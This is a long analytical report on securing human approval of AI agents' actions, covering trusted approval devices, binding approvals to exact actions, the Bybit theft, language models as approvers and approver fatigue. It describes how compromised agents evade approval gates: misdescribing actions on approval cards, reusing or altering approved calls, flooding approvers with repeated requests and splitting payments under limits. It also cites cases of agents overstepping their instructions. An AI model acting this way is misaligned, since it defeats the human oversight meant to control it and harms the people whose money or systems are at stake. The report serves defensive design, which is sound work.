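Only the person can make the physical movement that approval requires, but the agent can choose what that movement authorizes. The same is true of a controller's key switch. Once someone turns it to the program position, the controller accepts any project file.

The Wultra Talisman follows the same FIDO2 standard but adds the missing screen and keypad. The service puts the action in the challenge, the device displays it, and the user enters a PIN to sign. With these additions, the device provides strong I-HITL.

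A screen on another device might also work. In the Yubico, IBM and Auth0 system mentioned earlier, the login company Auth0 sends the approver a separate request such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". The approver then taps a YubiKey. Kaul, an IBM partner who co-wrote Yubico's description, presents the tap as a guarantee that nobody can remotely manipulate the authorization. The analysis by Breckenridge and colleagues implies that the tap alone can't guarantee this. If the request appears on a phone that the agent can't reach, the approver should see the true amount. If it appears in a browser on the agent's computer, the agent could change what the approver reads.

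A security key is still worth having. It stops a thief with a copied password, and it keeps an agent from approving anything while the owner is asleep. The agent has to wait for someone to touch the key, or persuade someone to do it.

### When the human hands over approval

People who must approve many requests may look for a way to avoid doing so. A company treasurer could leave a bank card in a reader connected to the computer and give the agent the PIN. The agent could then approve its own payments, and the bank couldn't distinguish its approvals from the treasurer's. Card readers therefore provide only weak I-HITL.

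Weak I-HITL is probably enough for someone who wants protection from their own agent, since they have no reason to defeat it. Strong I-HITL matters when someone else relies on the approval. A bank, for example, may need to know whether a customer who disputes a payment approved it. With strong I-HITL, a person who approved an action can't credibly blame the agent for it later. An employer may worry that operators will automate their own confirmations, and a regulator may want evidence of the human oversight a law requires.

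It has limits even in theory. The model assumes that agents can't physically operate devices, so it excludes a human who builds a machine to press the button. It also includes only one human and one device. In practice, the service has to establish whose device it is at enrolment. The owner might also lend the device to a colleague, which Breckenridge and colleagues say only a biometric check at every approval would prevent.

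### The Countersign prototype

Breckenridge and colleagues found that none of the existing phone apps they examined provides even weak I-HITL, so they built their own, called Countersign. It displays an action and signs it once the user approves.

On Android, the phone's secure hardware generates the signing key and does not export it. The service uses a certificate that leads back to Google to confirm that the key is in secure hardware and requires a biometric check for every use, and to identify the app that created it. Before each approval, the app gets a new statement from Google that the app is genuine and the phone's system is unmodified. To keep other apps from covering the request with a false one, Countersign blocks overlays and checks that its window is unobscured.

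Breckenridge and colleagues also wrote versions for iPhones and Ledger wallets. They ran all three versions on real devices, with the service checking the manufacturers' actual certificates. These runs show that the design works with current hardware. They did not report attacking Countersign itself, so the claim that it resists an agent depends on the proof and on assumptions about the devices.

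The most important assumption in phone approval is that the operating system has not been compromised. The secure hardware can confirm that a fingerprint matched, but not what was on the screen at the time. If an agent took over the operating system, it could display a harmless request and have the user's fingerprint authorise a harmful one. Google's statement helps only partly, because it relies on a check Android makes when the phone starts. An iPhone gives the service no evidence about whether the operating system is intact, and the service has to rely on the app's claim that each signature needs a biometric check.

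Android used to address this with *Protected Confirmation*, in which a protected part of the processor displayed the request, so the user's approval remained reliable even if the operating system was compromised. Breckenridge and colleagues want the feature restored, and say it was deprecated because few developers used it and it was expensive to maintain. Unless it returns, a Ledger wallet is the safer choice when very large losses are possible, since its secure chip controls the approval without relying on a phone's operating system. However, someone has to buy the wallet, carry it and install an app written for the purpose.

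Countersign has no backup for the signing key, because a user who could restore the key elsewhere could also give it to the agent. A user who loses the phone can't approve anything until they enrol a new one.

The service also has to change its software to check the proofs. This is manageable for a bank but harder for a waterworks, where most controllers accept commands without authentication. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that protecting local resources would require a local service isolated from the agent. In a plant, this could be a computer in front of the PLC that forwards a command only if it comes with a valid proof. This would work only if the agent had no other route to the PLC, so it depends on the segmentation described earlier.

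### Keys that an agent can use but not copy

Secure hardware can also hold the agent's own credentials. Many agents now use keys stored in ordinary files or in memory, where malicious software or a manipulated agent can read them. If the key is in a secure chip, the agent can use the chip to sign but can't extract the key.

This protects against theft, but not against misuse by the agent that holds the credential. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) note that the chip can't distinguish a request the operator wanted from one an attacker planted in a document, so they put several checks in front of it. If the operator knows in advance exactly what the agent should sign, they register a digital fingerprint of that document, and the system rejects anything else. Otherwise, the system asks a person.

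In Sambrook and Sovio's tests with planted instructions, the attack success rate fell from 18.1% without the checks to zero with them, over 144 trials. Zero successes in that many trials is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%. One of the checks used a language model to judge whether a request matched the operator's intent, and a misleading but plausible file name fooled it every time. Sambrook and Sovio conclude that the guarantee can't depend on this check. When nothing was registered in advance, the guarantee depends on asking a person, so the system still needs an approval channel that the agent can't reach.

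*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a broader design that combines protected agent keys with human approval. A separate program holds a different key for each service the agent uses. A person signs a *mandate* that lists the permitted services and actions, an expiry date, and the actions that need fresh approval. The agent can work freely within the mandate except when an action needs fresh approval. The program then sends a description of the action to the person's own device, and the approval covers only that action.

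Ganesan also has the harness, rather than the model, supply the service's address. So an agent fooled by a fake bank website can't use the real bank's key there. But planted instructions could still make the agent misuse a service that the mandate allows.

Nobody has built the full design, so its effectiveness has not been measured. Ganesan compares it with five real incidents and judges that it would have blocked three and contained two. The design assumes that no attacker has administrator control of the agent's computer. An attacker with that control could defeat the software check on which program is asking for a signature. If the person reads the draft mandate on that computer, which the design permits, the attacker might also be able to change the displayed text before the person signs.

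### Where the approver has to be

The theorem requires a trusted entity, but no one has to be on site. An engineer in another country can approve an action securely with a Ledger wallet. Clicking "confirm" on a compromised workstation is not secure, even if the operator is in the control room. The confirmation box proposed after the Ukrainian attacks had this flaw.

An approval channel out of the agent's reach weakens one argument for local authorization. A trusted device, such as a hardware wallet, stops software from forging an approval, so no one has to drive to the site for that reason. Requiring someone to be there has other benefits, though. A person on site can check the gauge at the valve, which the wallet does not show. Travel also limits how many commands one person can approve, whereas an engineer with a wallet could approve commands to a hundred pumping stations in an afternoon.

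The model also leaves out whether the approver pays attention. In the formal definition, the human's decision is a single yes-or-no bit, and the proof lets the adversary choose it. Approval-binding therefore holds even if the person approves every request without reading it.

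## Tying an approval to the exact action

Even if an approver reads every request on a device the agent can't reach, the approval can fail in two ways. First, the system may carry out something other than what the approver permitted. For example, an agent that gets a six-digit code from a phone app for a $50 invoice could use it for a $5,000 transfer. Second, the text on the device may misdescribe the action, which can happen if the agent itself wrote a message such as "Sending the weekly report to your boss".

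Kodathala and colleagues therefore add to their test of independence the requirement that the approval commit to exactly the action that the system executes. This takes two protections. *Effect binding* ties an approval to one exact action, so that nobody can use it for another. *Trusted rendering* means that code outside the agent's control generates what the approver sees from the action itself. They built a system with both, called ASU (Agent Step-Up), but credit the binding method to earlier designs and use ASU mainly to measure what each protection contributes.

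### From a tool call to a single execution

In one example, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. An attacker has taken over the agent and makes it add a blind copy to an address the attacker controls. Under ASU, the agent has no password for the mail server and can only submit its tool call to a gateway, a program on a separate computer that holds the credentials.

The gateway first puts the call in a standard form, because the same action can be written in many ways. It lower-cases email addresses, writes file paths out in full and puts the fields in a fixed order. Each tool has a fixed list of permitted arguments, and the gateway refuses a call that contains any others. The result is a *descriptor*, which records the tool, the type of effect, every argument and recipient, the session and an expiry time, but not the agent's explanation.

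Next, the gateway computes a digest of the descriptor with SHA-256, a standard function that turns a text of any length into 256 bits. The same text always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. The email with the blind copy therefore has a different digest from the email without it. The gateway then follows its policy to allow the call, refuse it or ask the user. If it asks, it stores the descriptor and gives the agent only a reference number.

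The user opens a page that the gateway sends directly to their phone. The page shows an approval card that the gateway generated from the stored descriptor. For this email, the card's title names both recipients, and a risk note states how many there are. The agent's explanation is in a separate box labelled as untrusted.

Two different actions must never produce the same card, even though the agent chooses some of the values shown on it. ASU therefore makes invisible characters visible, shortens very long values with a warning, and keeps field names chosen by the agent separate from ASU's own labels.

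If the user approves, the phone signs a challenge with a passkey. Writing *h* for the descriptor's digest, the challenge is

c = SHA-256(*h*, *id*, *n*, *g*)

where *id* is the reference number, *n* is a random number for this request, and *g* is the digest of any standing permission the user grants at the same time. ASU also puts these fields in a standard form, so that no other combination of values produces the same input. The signature then covers this email under this reference number and nothing else.

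When the agent returns with the reference number, the gateway marks the approval as used and sends the email from its own stored copy. If the agent resubmits the call with different arguments, the digests don't match and the gateway runs nothing. The gateway also rejects an approval that has already been used. It takes about 3.5 milliseconds to process the call and about as long to check the signature, so almost all the delay comes from the network and the person.

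Kodathala and colleagues checked the design with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. Tamarin proved that, for any number of sessions, the gateway executes only what the user approved, and only once. The proof that it executes only what the user approved depends on three assumptions: the user decides from the trusted part of the card, only the rightful owner can enrol the first device, and the page displays the same action that it sends to the passkey for signing. When the researchers removed any one of these, Tamarin found an attack.

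If the user relies on the agent's explanation, the agent can write "send 5 to alice" on a request to pay 500 to an attacker. The phone's signature will correctly match the payment of 500, but it will be poor evidence of what the user meant to approve.

For industrial equipment, the descriptor fixes the command but not its physical effect. An approval to set a controller's chlorine value to 2.5 has the same digest even if an intruder has altered the logic that uses the value. A plant could include a digest of the controller's current program in the descriptor and refuse to execute the command if the program has changed. It could also make approvals expire within minutes, since a dose that was right before heavy rain may be wrong afterwards.

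### European payment rules

Banks in the European Union must already tie approvals to specific payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires a bank to make the customer aware of the amount and the payee when it applies strong authentication to an online payment. The code that authorises the payment must be specific to both, and changing either invalidates it. The regulation calls this *dynamic linking*. The bank may also accept each code only once.

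The bank must also protect the authenticity and integrity of the information it displays to the customer. If the customer approves on a general-purpose device such as a phone, the bank has to use separate secure environments on the device and check for tampering. The law therefore doesn't require a second device if the first keeps the approval separate from other software.

Dynamic linking covers only the payee and the amount. These usually capture most of what matters in a payment, but an email may do harm through its attachment or a second recipient. Kodathala and colleagues tested an approval card that showed only payee and amount, although the gateway still bound the approval to every argument. With a simulated approver that sometimes overlooks details, 20% of attacks succeeded, compared with 6% for the full card.

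Batches of payments are harder to handle because the code must be specific to both the total and the payees. Someone asked the EU's banking regulator, the EBA, how a bank could do this when a batch file might contain thousands of account numbers. A digest covers thousands of payments as easily as one, but nobody can check thousands of payees on a phone. An agent that prepares work in bulk would cause the same problem, and showing the approver a summary card would bring back the risk of missing the one bad item.

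The EU is preparing new payment legislation. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents member governments, adopted its position on 29 October 2026. Parliament has yet to vote, so the existing rules still apply.

### What the Bybit signers saw and what they signed

On 21 February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion from a wallet that required approval from at least three people. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs how attackers deceived the signers by altering the code of a web page the signers used, which was run by Safe, a wallet provider. The page displayed what looked like a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but it sent a different request for signature, which replaced the program controlling the wallet with one that the attackers controlled.

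Binding worked as designed at Bybit. The signatures were valid only for the request that the network executed. The attack succeeded because the page the signers relied on had been altered. Requiring several signers didn't help, since they all relied on the same page.

The signers also had hardware wallets, but these did not prevent the theft. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, said he did not check the transaction on his Ledger device. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* cites an analyst who says the signers approved the transaction without verifying the full details on the device.

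Checking would probably not have been enough. According to Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), the hardware wallets did not show signers the full meaning of what they were approving. Rivas and colleagues compared the real and false requests as a wallet would display them. The important differences were in data that people can't read and in an operation code that changed from 0 to 1. Bybit had signed a legitimate request with the same code about five weeks earlier, so even a signer who noticed the 1 might have accepted it. The favourable rating of Ledger wallets in the previous section assumed an app written to display the action clearly. Without one, the wallet may display the request accurately but in a form the approver can't interpret.

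Trail of Bits recommends that signers recalculate the transaction's digest on a separate, secure computer and compare it byte by byte with the one on the hardware wallet. This catches a substituted transaction if the second computer has the correct details from an independent source. But the digest is 64 hexadecimal characters long, and busy executives would probably not compare it carefully for every routine transfer. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet program that can only make ordinary transfers, so that the hardware wallet can display each request in readable form. This seems more reliable because it also removes the dangerous operation.

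Qin and Duan's (2026) study of cryptocurrency wallet users, *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, supports the case for readable requests. Of the 50 users surveyed, 78% said they checked the amount and 71% the recipient, but few examined other fields. When 30 participants inspected simulated requests, 40% said they would sign one that was a phishing attempt. Qin and Duan then built a prototype that translates each request into plain language with warnings, and tested it in an experiment with 128 people. Those using it identified risky requests more accurately than those with an ordinary wallet screen, and reported less mental effort.

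No agent was trying to mislead these participants about its own action, so the benefit may differ in size when one is. Clear wording also has to come from code the attacker can't alter. At Bybit, a plain-language explanation on the compromised page would have described a different transaction from the one being approved.

### How the protections performed in tests

Kodathala and colleagues compared nine approval designs on the same gateway, including ASU and versions that lack one or more of its protections. They ran 27,108 scripted trials, in which a compromised agent used one prepared technique at a time. They also replayed recorded tool calls from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against planted instructions, using 609 pairs of one user task and one attacker task. They counted an attack as successful only if a mock record of payments, messages and files showed the harmful effect,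 whatever the agent reported.

Simple programs played the approver in these tests instead of people. One compares the entire card with what the user's task should produce, which the researchers consider better than any person could do. Another reads only the prominent fields and misses differences at assumed rates, such as 20% for a changed name before the @ in an email address and 5% for a plainly different domain. A third treats whatever the agent writes as true. Thousands of trials make the averages precise but don't correct wrong assumptions about how people behave.

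Binding each approval to an exact action gave the clearest result. When an approval covered a whole session, a compromised agent succeeded every time it tried to change the arguments after approval or use the approval twice. Both attacks always failed against ASU, as the researchers expected, because its design rules them out. The trials therefore mainly confirm that the software follows the design.

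Many existing tools lack this protection. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software packages that developers use to build or run agents. They could measure how tightly an approval was tied to the action for eight approval mechanisms. Three tied it fully and one partly. In the other four, after the approval, someone other than the approver could change what ran. Google's protocol for agent payments and a Microsoft approval design did better, rejecting attempts to change an approved action. But the sample card for Google's protocol displayed a name the merchant chose, while the signature covered the merchant's identification number, so two different payees could look the same.

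Trusted rendering made the most difference when the agent described the user's task while requesting the attacker's action. In AgentDojo tests of this deception, the attack succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the card and 3% of the time when the gateway drew it. All the remaining successes were actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

Those figures are for the approver that compares the whole card. For the approver that believes the agent, the rate stayed at 0.54 with ASU's card because the agent's explanation was still on the screen. Removing the explanation lowered the rate to 0.05. An owner could therefore leave it out, but an approver who hasn't followed the agent's work may then have little idea why the agent requested the action.

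ASU also lets the user tick a box to allow similar actions in future. The gateway fixes the recipients and accounts in this standing permission and limits the amount, number of uses and duration. In the test where the agent tried to extend a permission to a new recipient, ticking the box cut attack success from 0.20 to zero for the approver that overlooks details. But with a careless approver, programmed to approve 30% of requests without reading them, attack success rose from 0.30 to 0.70 because one careless tick also approved later actions.

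The protections did not prevent ordinary work in these simulations. All 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks finished, with an average of 0.75 approval requests per task.

### Language models as approvers

Some agent systems already send approval requests to a language model instead of a person. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 current models from nine vendors in this role. Each model received the user's original request and an approval request for one action. The approval requests covered 23 attacks and 11 harmless actions that looked somewhat suspicious, and the models made 6,120 decisions in all.

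The models refused 30% of the attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% with the trusted card, and every model improved. In the email example, all 15 models approved when they read the agent's description and refused when the card displayed the blind copy.

The agent's description left out the blind copy, so no reader could have caught it. Some harmful and harmless requests even had identical descriptions. The low figure therefore does not mean that the models were careless. The comparison is good evidence that approvers need accurate information, but not a basis for ranking the models' judgement.

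With the trusted card, the models also refused 16% of the harmless actions, compared with none when they saw the agent's description. Of these 103 refusals, 88 objected to placeholder text that the researchers had used instead of real message bodies. Without those 88, the rate would be about 2%. The placeholders do not explain the high catch rate, which would still be 92% if every refusal that mentioned one counted as a miss. Real messages might cause other false alarms, since a fuller card gives an approver more to object to.

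The models could also compare each action with the user's exact request, which some approvers could not do. If an agent at a waterworks proposes a new chlorine dose on its own initiative, the approver has no request to compare it with and must judge whether the dose is right. This experiment did not test that. The models did worst, at 88%, on attacks that openly substituted a plausible value, such as an account number with two digits swapped. A wrong set point would probably look more like this than like a hidden blind copy.

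A model could still be useful to filter requests before a person sees them. This is cheap, since all the calls in the experiment cost $8.48 in total. But the model's approval shouldn't replace a required human one. Microsoft's design enforces this by rejecting a language model's output at a stage that requires a person.

### Why a second device made no measurable difference

Kodathala and colleagues also tested a version of ASU that displays the trusted card on the agent's own computer and takes the user's answer there, without a phone or signature. It did as well as the full system in 137 of 140 combinations of scenario and approver, and in every AgentDojo comparison. The three differences came from the box for allowing similar actions, which this version didn't offer.

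Given the experiment's design, a second device could hardly have improved the results. The attacker controlled the agent but never the computer's display, so the card on the computer was as trustworthy as the one on the phone. The simulated approvers also read both cards in the same way.

The result suggests that if the operating system keeps the agent away from the confirmation window, an owner may get most of the benefit without buying anything. The phone matters when that separation fails. It also produces a signature that a bank or court can check later, which the simpler version does not.

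To settle the question, researchers would have to let the attack reach the computer. They could give an agent control of the screen and mouse, then run the same tasks with the confirmation on the computer and on a phone. An agent that can draw over the window and click the button will defeat confirmation on the computer, as the theorem on trusted devices implies. It would be more informative to measure how often agents gain that control on ordinary, well-configured computers. Breckenridge and colleagues found that agents got past approval gates within their reach, which suggests that this would sometimes happen.

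A separate experiment would need human participants. People might read a request more carefully on a phone because it interrupts them, or less carefully because the screen is small and they are doing something else.

### Repeated requests

Binding and trusted rendering do little to stop an agent that keeps making requests. In Kodathala and colleagues' scripted trials, an agent could make up to 30 different harmful requests in one session. With no limits on requests, it always got at least one past the approver that overlooks details. ASU's limits lowered the agent's success rate to between 45% and 60%, depending on the policy. Every other design that bound the action did equally badly.

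If an approver misses each bad request with probability *p*, the chance of approving at least one of *n* independent bad requests is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An approver who misses one in five will approve at least one of 30 with probability above 0.99. If the system locks the agent out after three refusals, the probability is still 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. To lower it to 0.05 with three attempts, the approver would have to miss fewer than one in 50.

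ASU allows one pending request per session and six calls a minute, and it locks the agent out after three refusals. These limits are stricter than usual. The researchers were able to check for limits in seven software packages and found none, and in five of those packages a single step by the model produced 20 pending approvals. The drawback of a lockout is that an agent that has made three bad requests may then be unable to make an urgent good one.

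After the first refusal of a clearly harmful request, an owner could treat the agent as possibly compromised and have a person investigate it before it can ask again. This would give the agent fewer chances to get a harmful request approved. The owner could also require a second approver after a refusal, but if both approvers read the same card, they may well miss the same thing.

Asking about fewer actions might keep approvers more alert. In a simulation of approval fatigue, where each request made the next approval more likely, the attack success rate was 0.35 when approvers were asked about everything, 0.31 when they were asked only about amounts and new payees, and 0.62 when they were never asked. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so the small difference between the first two is weak evidence for asking less.

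Most of the attacks that succeeded under the selective policy used actions that no longer required approval. Whoever chooses those exemptions has to consider how an attacker could use them. In another scenario, the agent split $500 into ten payments of $50, each too small to need approval. This worked every time until the researchers had the gateway add up recent payments and require approval once the total passed a limit.

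## Whether the approver notices a bad request

Real approvers, unlike the programs in those simulations, have to do four things correctly. Suppose an agent at a waterworks asks to lower the chlorine dose just after heavy rain. To stop the change, the operator has to notice the request instead of clicking through it, understand what the new dose would do, compare that with what the plant needs, and be free to refuse. Someone who manages each step nine times in ten will complete all four only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

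### How people treat permission requests

The best data come from Claude Code, which for a long time asked users by default before running commands or changing files. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading. The rate alone doesn't show this, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is bad, a perfect approver would still accept 99.9%. Better evidence is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work. They evidently read plans, although they may often reject them because they want something different rather than because the plans are dangerous.

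Many users also turn the requests off. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, use of automatic approval rises from about 20% among new users to over 40% among people with at least 750 sessions, while interruptions rise from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and interrupt it when something looks wrong. This is reasonable for code they can restore from a saved version, but much riskier for making a payment or opening a valve, where the harm may come before anyone can interrupt.

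Developers report similar behavior. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully.

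Developers who are careful elsewhere in their work don't seem to be much more careful when approving an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported more unreviewed approvals than the others for six of the seven types of action. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were also more likely to report often skipping close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much they used agents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the survey can't explain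 the pattern. But a plant shouldn't assume that its most safety-conscious engineer will read every request.

### How often people catch a planted request

Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not explain all of this drop, since people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner.

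The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people guarding their own systems might do better. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change. Still, as in real work, the bad request came without warning among many ordinary ones.

The product change was auto mode, in which a separate AI model checks each risky action in place of the user. It sees the user's messages and the proposed commands but not the agent's explanations. This classifier blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw. Its error rate depends heavily on the test:

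| Test of the classifier | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents | Blocked 0.4% by mistake |
| 52 real actions in which Claude overstepped its instructions | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, after improvements | Missed 7% |
| 128 ambiguous scenarios in an outside stress test | Missed 81% |

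The last row is from Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which attributes many of the misses to file edits that bypass the classifier. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

People are also poor at noticing when an agent has been manipulated to work against them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people everyday tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had secretly manipulated. Only 8.6% perceived the attack. Technical experts sometimes did worse than others because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content. Most of the study took place in conversation with the agent, so it measures whether people become suspicious more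 than whether they would refuse a request at an approval gate. Warnings in the study worked best when they interrupted the task and the user could check them easily.

### One bad request in 1,000

Suppose an operator receives 1,000 requests, one of them bad. The operator catches 80% of bad requests and wrongly refuses 2% of good ones. On average, the operator refuses 20 good requests and 0.8 bad ones, so about one refusal in 26 is correct. After investigating two dozen false alarms, most people would start approving requests they had doubts about. They would then refuse fewer good requests but also miss more bad ones.

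The operator also gets little practice at spotting bad requests. At 20 requests a day, a bad one arrives about every 50 working days. An operator who approved everything would be right 99.9% of the time and might go months without learning of a mistake.

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even if they are trying hard to find it. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for a target object. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did.

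One remedy is to plant extra bad requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes testing reviewers with wrong requests that the system blocks before they take effect. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into baggage scans. The tests give approvers practice and let the owner estimate how often approvers miss bad requests, but a reliable estimate requires many tests. An approver who catches all of 20 planted requests could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14%.

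### Alarm floods and login prompts

Industrial plants have had this problem with alarms for decades. Most alarm design follows the American standard ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British engineering users' association. IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, draws on both to define an alarm flood as more alarms than an operator can handle, for example over ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. ABB, which makes control systems, gives EEMUA 191's targets as less than one alarm per ten minutes in steady operation and under ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Emerson, another manufacturer, lists a looser typical target of one or two per ten minutes, or fewer than 288 a day.

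Reviewing an approval request probably takes at least as much thought as responding to an alarm, so these figures are a reasonable ceiling for an agent's requests. Many agents would exceed it. Even the ASU system's limit of six calls a minute would allow 60 requests in ten minutes if every call needed approval.

Alarm rates well below a flood can also be harmful. In September 1998, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. HPOG, an oil and gas safety group, reports that the operators routinely ignored alarms, which came at 300 to 400 a day, or only two or three every ten minutes. There were 8,500 alarms during one incident.

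Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is cautious about relying on operators. Its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classes an alarm and the operator's response as a safety instrumented system, like the automatic shutdown systems described earlier, if together they reduce risk more than tenfold. A tenfold reduction requires the operator to fail at most once in ten times. Anthropic's testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands, so they reduced the risk by a factor of less than 1.2.

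An approver who notices a bad request may still accept it if the requests keep coming. In September 2022, an attacker with a stolen password repeatedly tried to log in as a contractor for Uber, and each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. According to Uber, the contractor refused at first but eventually accepted one. Many login services now make the user type in a number from the login screen, which someone who didn't start the login can't see. An approval gate could similarly require the operator to type the new chlorine dose. This would prevent approval by an absent-minded tap, though the operator might still copy the figure without thinking.

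### Understanding a request and comparing it with intent

A person can read a request in full and still not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. One such request was to run a script called setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

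Sometimes the exact action is clear but the harm depends on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so binding the approval to the exact action doesn't help. Similarly, an agent in a plant might ask to silence a low-chlorine alarm on Monday and to lower the chlorine dose on Tuesday.

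Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 people, 20 for each screen. Everyone judged six harmless and six harmful requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
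| The same information, organised around its consequences | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising that information could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. Half of the requests in this experiment were harmful. If only one in 1,000 were, people would probably miss a larger share of them.

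A better display can also make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that browses the web. The display designed for the last study helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, and people who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. The groups were small, but the result is a reason not to judge a display by how much its users like it.

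Comparing a request with the user's intent is even harder when the agent's idea seems helpful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which nobody had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones. They approved 88% of requests to call the airport and confirm a flight, but only 21% of requests to post publicly that the user was travelling. They seem to have judged actions more by whether they liked them than by whether they were part of the task.

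Another group in Yan's experiment first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. They then received about 11 requests instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually. The groups aren't strictly comparable, because people who chose "never" for a category didn't see those requests. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that people will refuse more if they are asked less often.

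### Freedom to refuse

Much less evidence exists on whether approvers feel free to refuse. Participants in the experiments faced almost no consequences for refusing. At work, an operator who refuses a good command may stop production and have to explain why, while one who approves a bad command can at least say that the agent recommended it.

The explosion and fires that followed a plant upset at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in July 1994 are an example of pressure to continue. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists among the causes that staff tried to keep a unit running when they should have shut it down. An agent's purpose can also create this pressure. A developer told Salerno and colleagues that stopping to approve things "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

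*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of automation weakens the skills needed for oversight, so approvers may also lose the confidence to disagree. It recommends rotating staff, training people to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate pauses. It is a position paper and doesn't measure whether these steps improve decisions.

An organisation could at least let operators refuse without giving a reason and leave refusals out of their performance reviews. It also needs to decide what the agent does after a refusal. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise the agent may propose a slightly different version of the same action.

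### Whether being on site helps

A person at the equipment can check things that a remote approver can't. In Maroochy Shire, Yager learned more from visiting a pumping station than his company had from reinstalling the software. An operator beside a dosing pump can hear whether it is running, and can test the water with a handheld kit that isn't connected to the PLC.

But people on site often rely on the same screens as everyone else. At the Milford Haven refinery, where the operators were on site throughout, the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre records that the operators didn't know the valve had stuck, that the screens made it hard for them to find the cause, and that alarms overwhelmed them.

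The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is evidence for both sides. Operators on site took a control-room light to mean that a relief valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. They believed this for more than two hours while cooling water escaped. Then a supervisor arriving for the next shift noticed that the pipe beyond the valve was too hot and had a backup valve closed. The temperature reading had been available all along. A separate instrument helped, as did a person who hadn't already accepted the wrong explanation.

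A local operator may also not know the state of the wider system. A technician at a substation can confirm that a breaker is in good condition, but may not know what a dispatcher at the control centre would know, that another line is out of service and opening this breaker would cut off a hospital. A person working alone on site can also cause the error, as happened at Oldsmar if the city manager is right.

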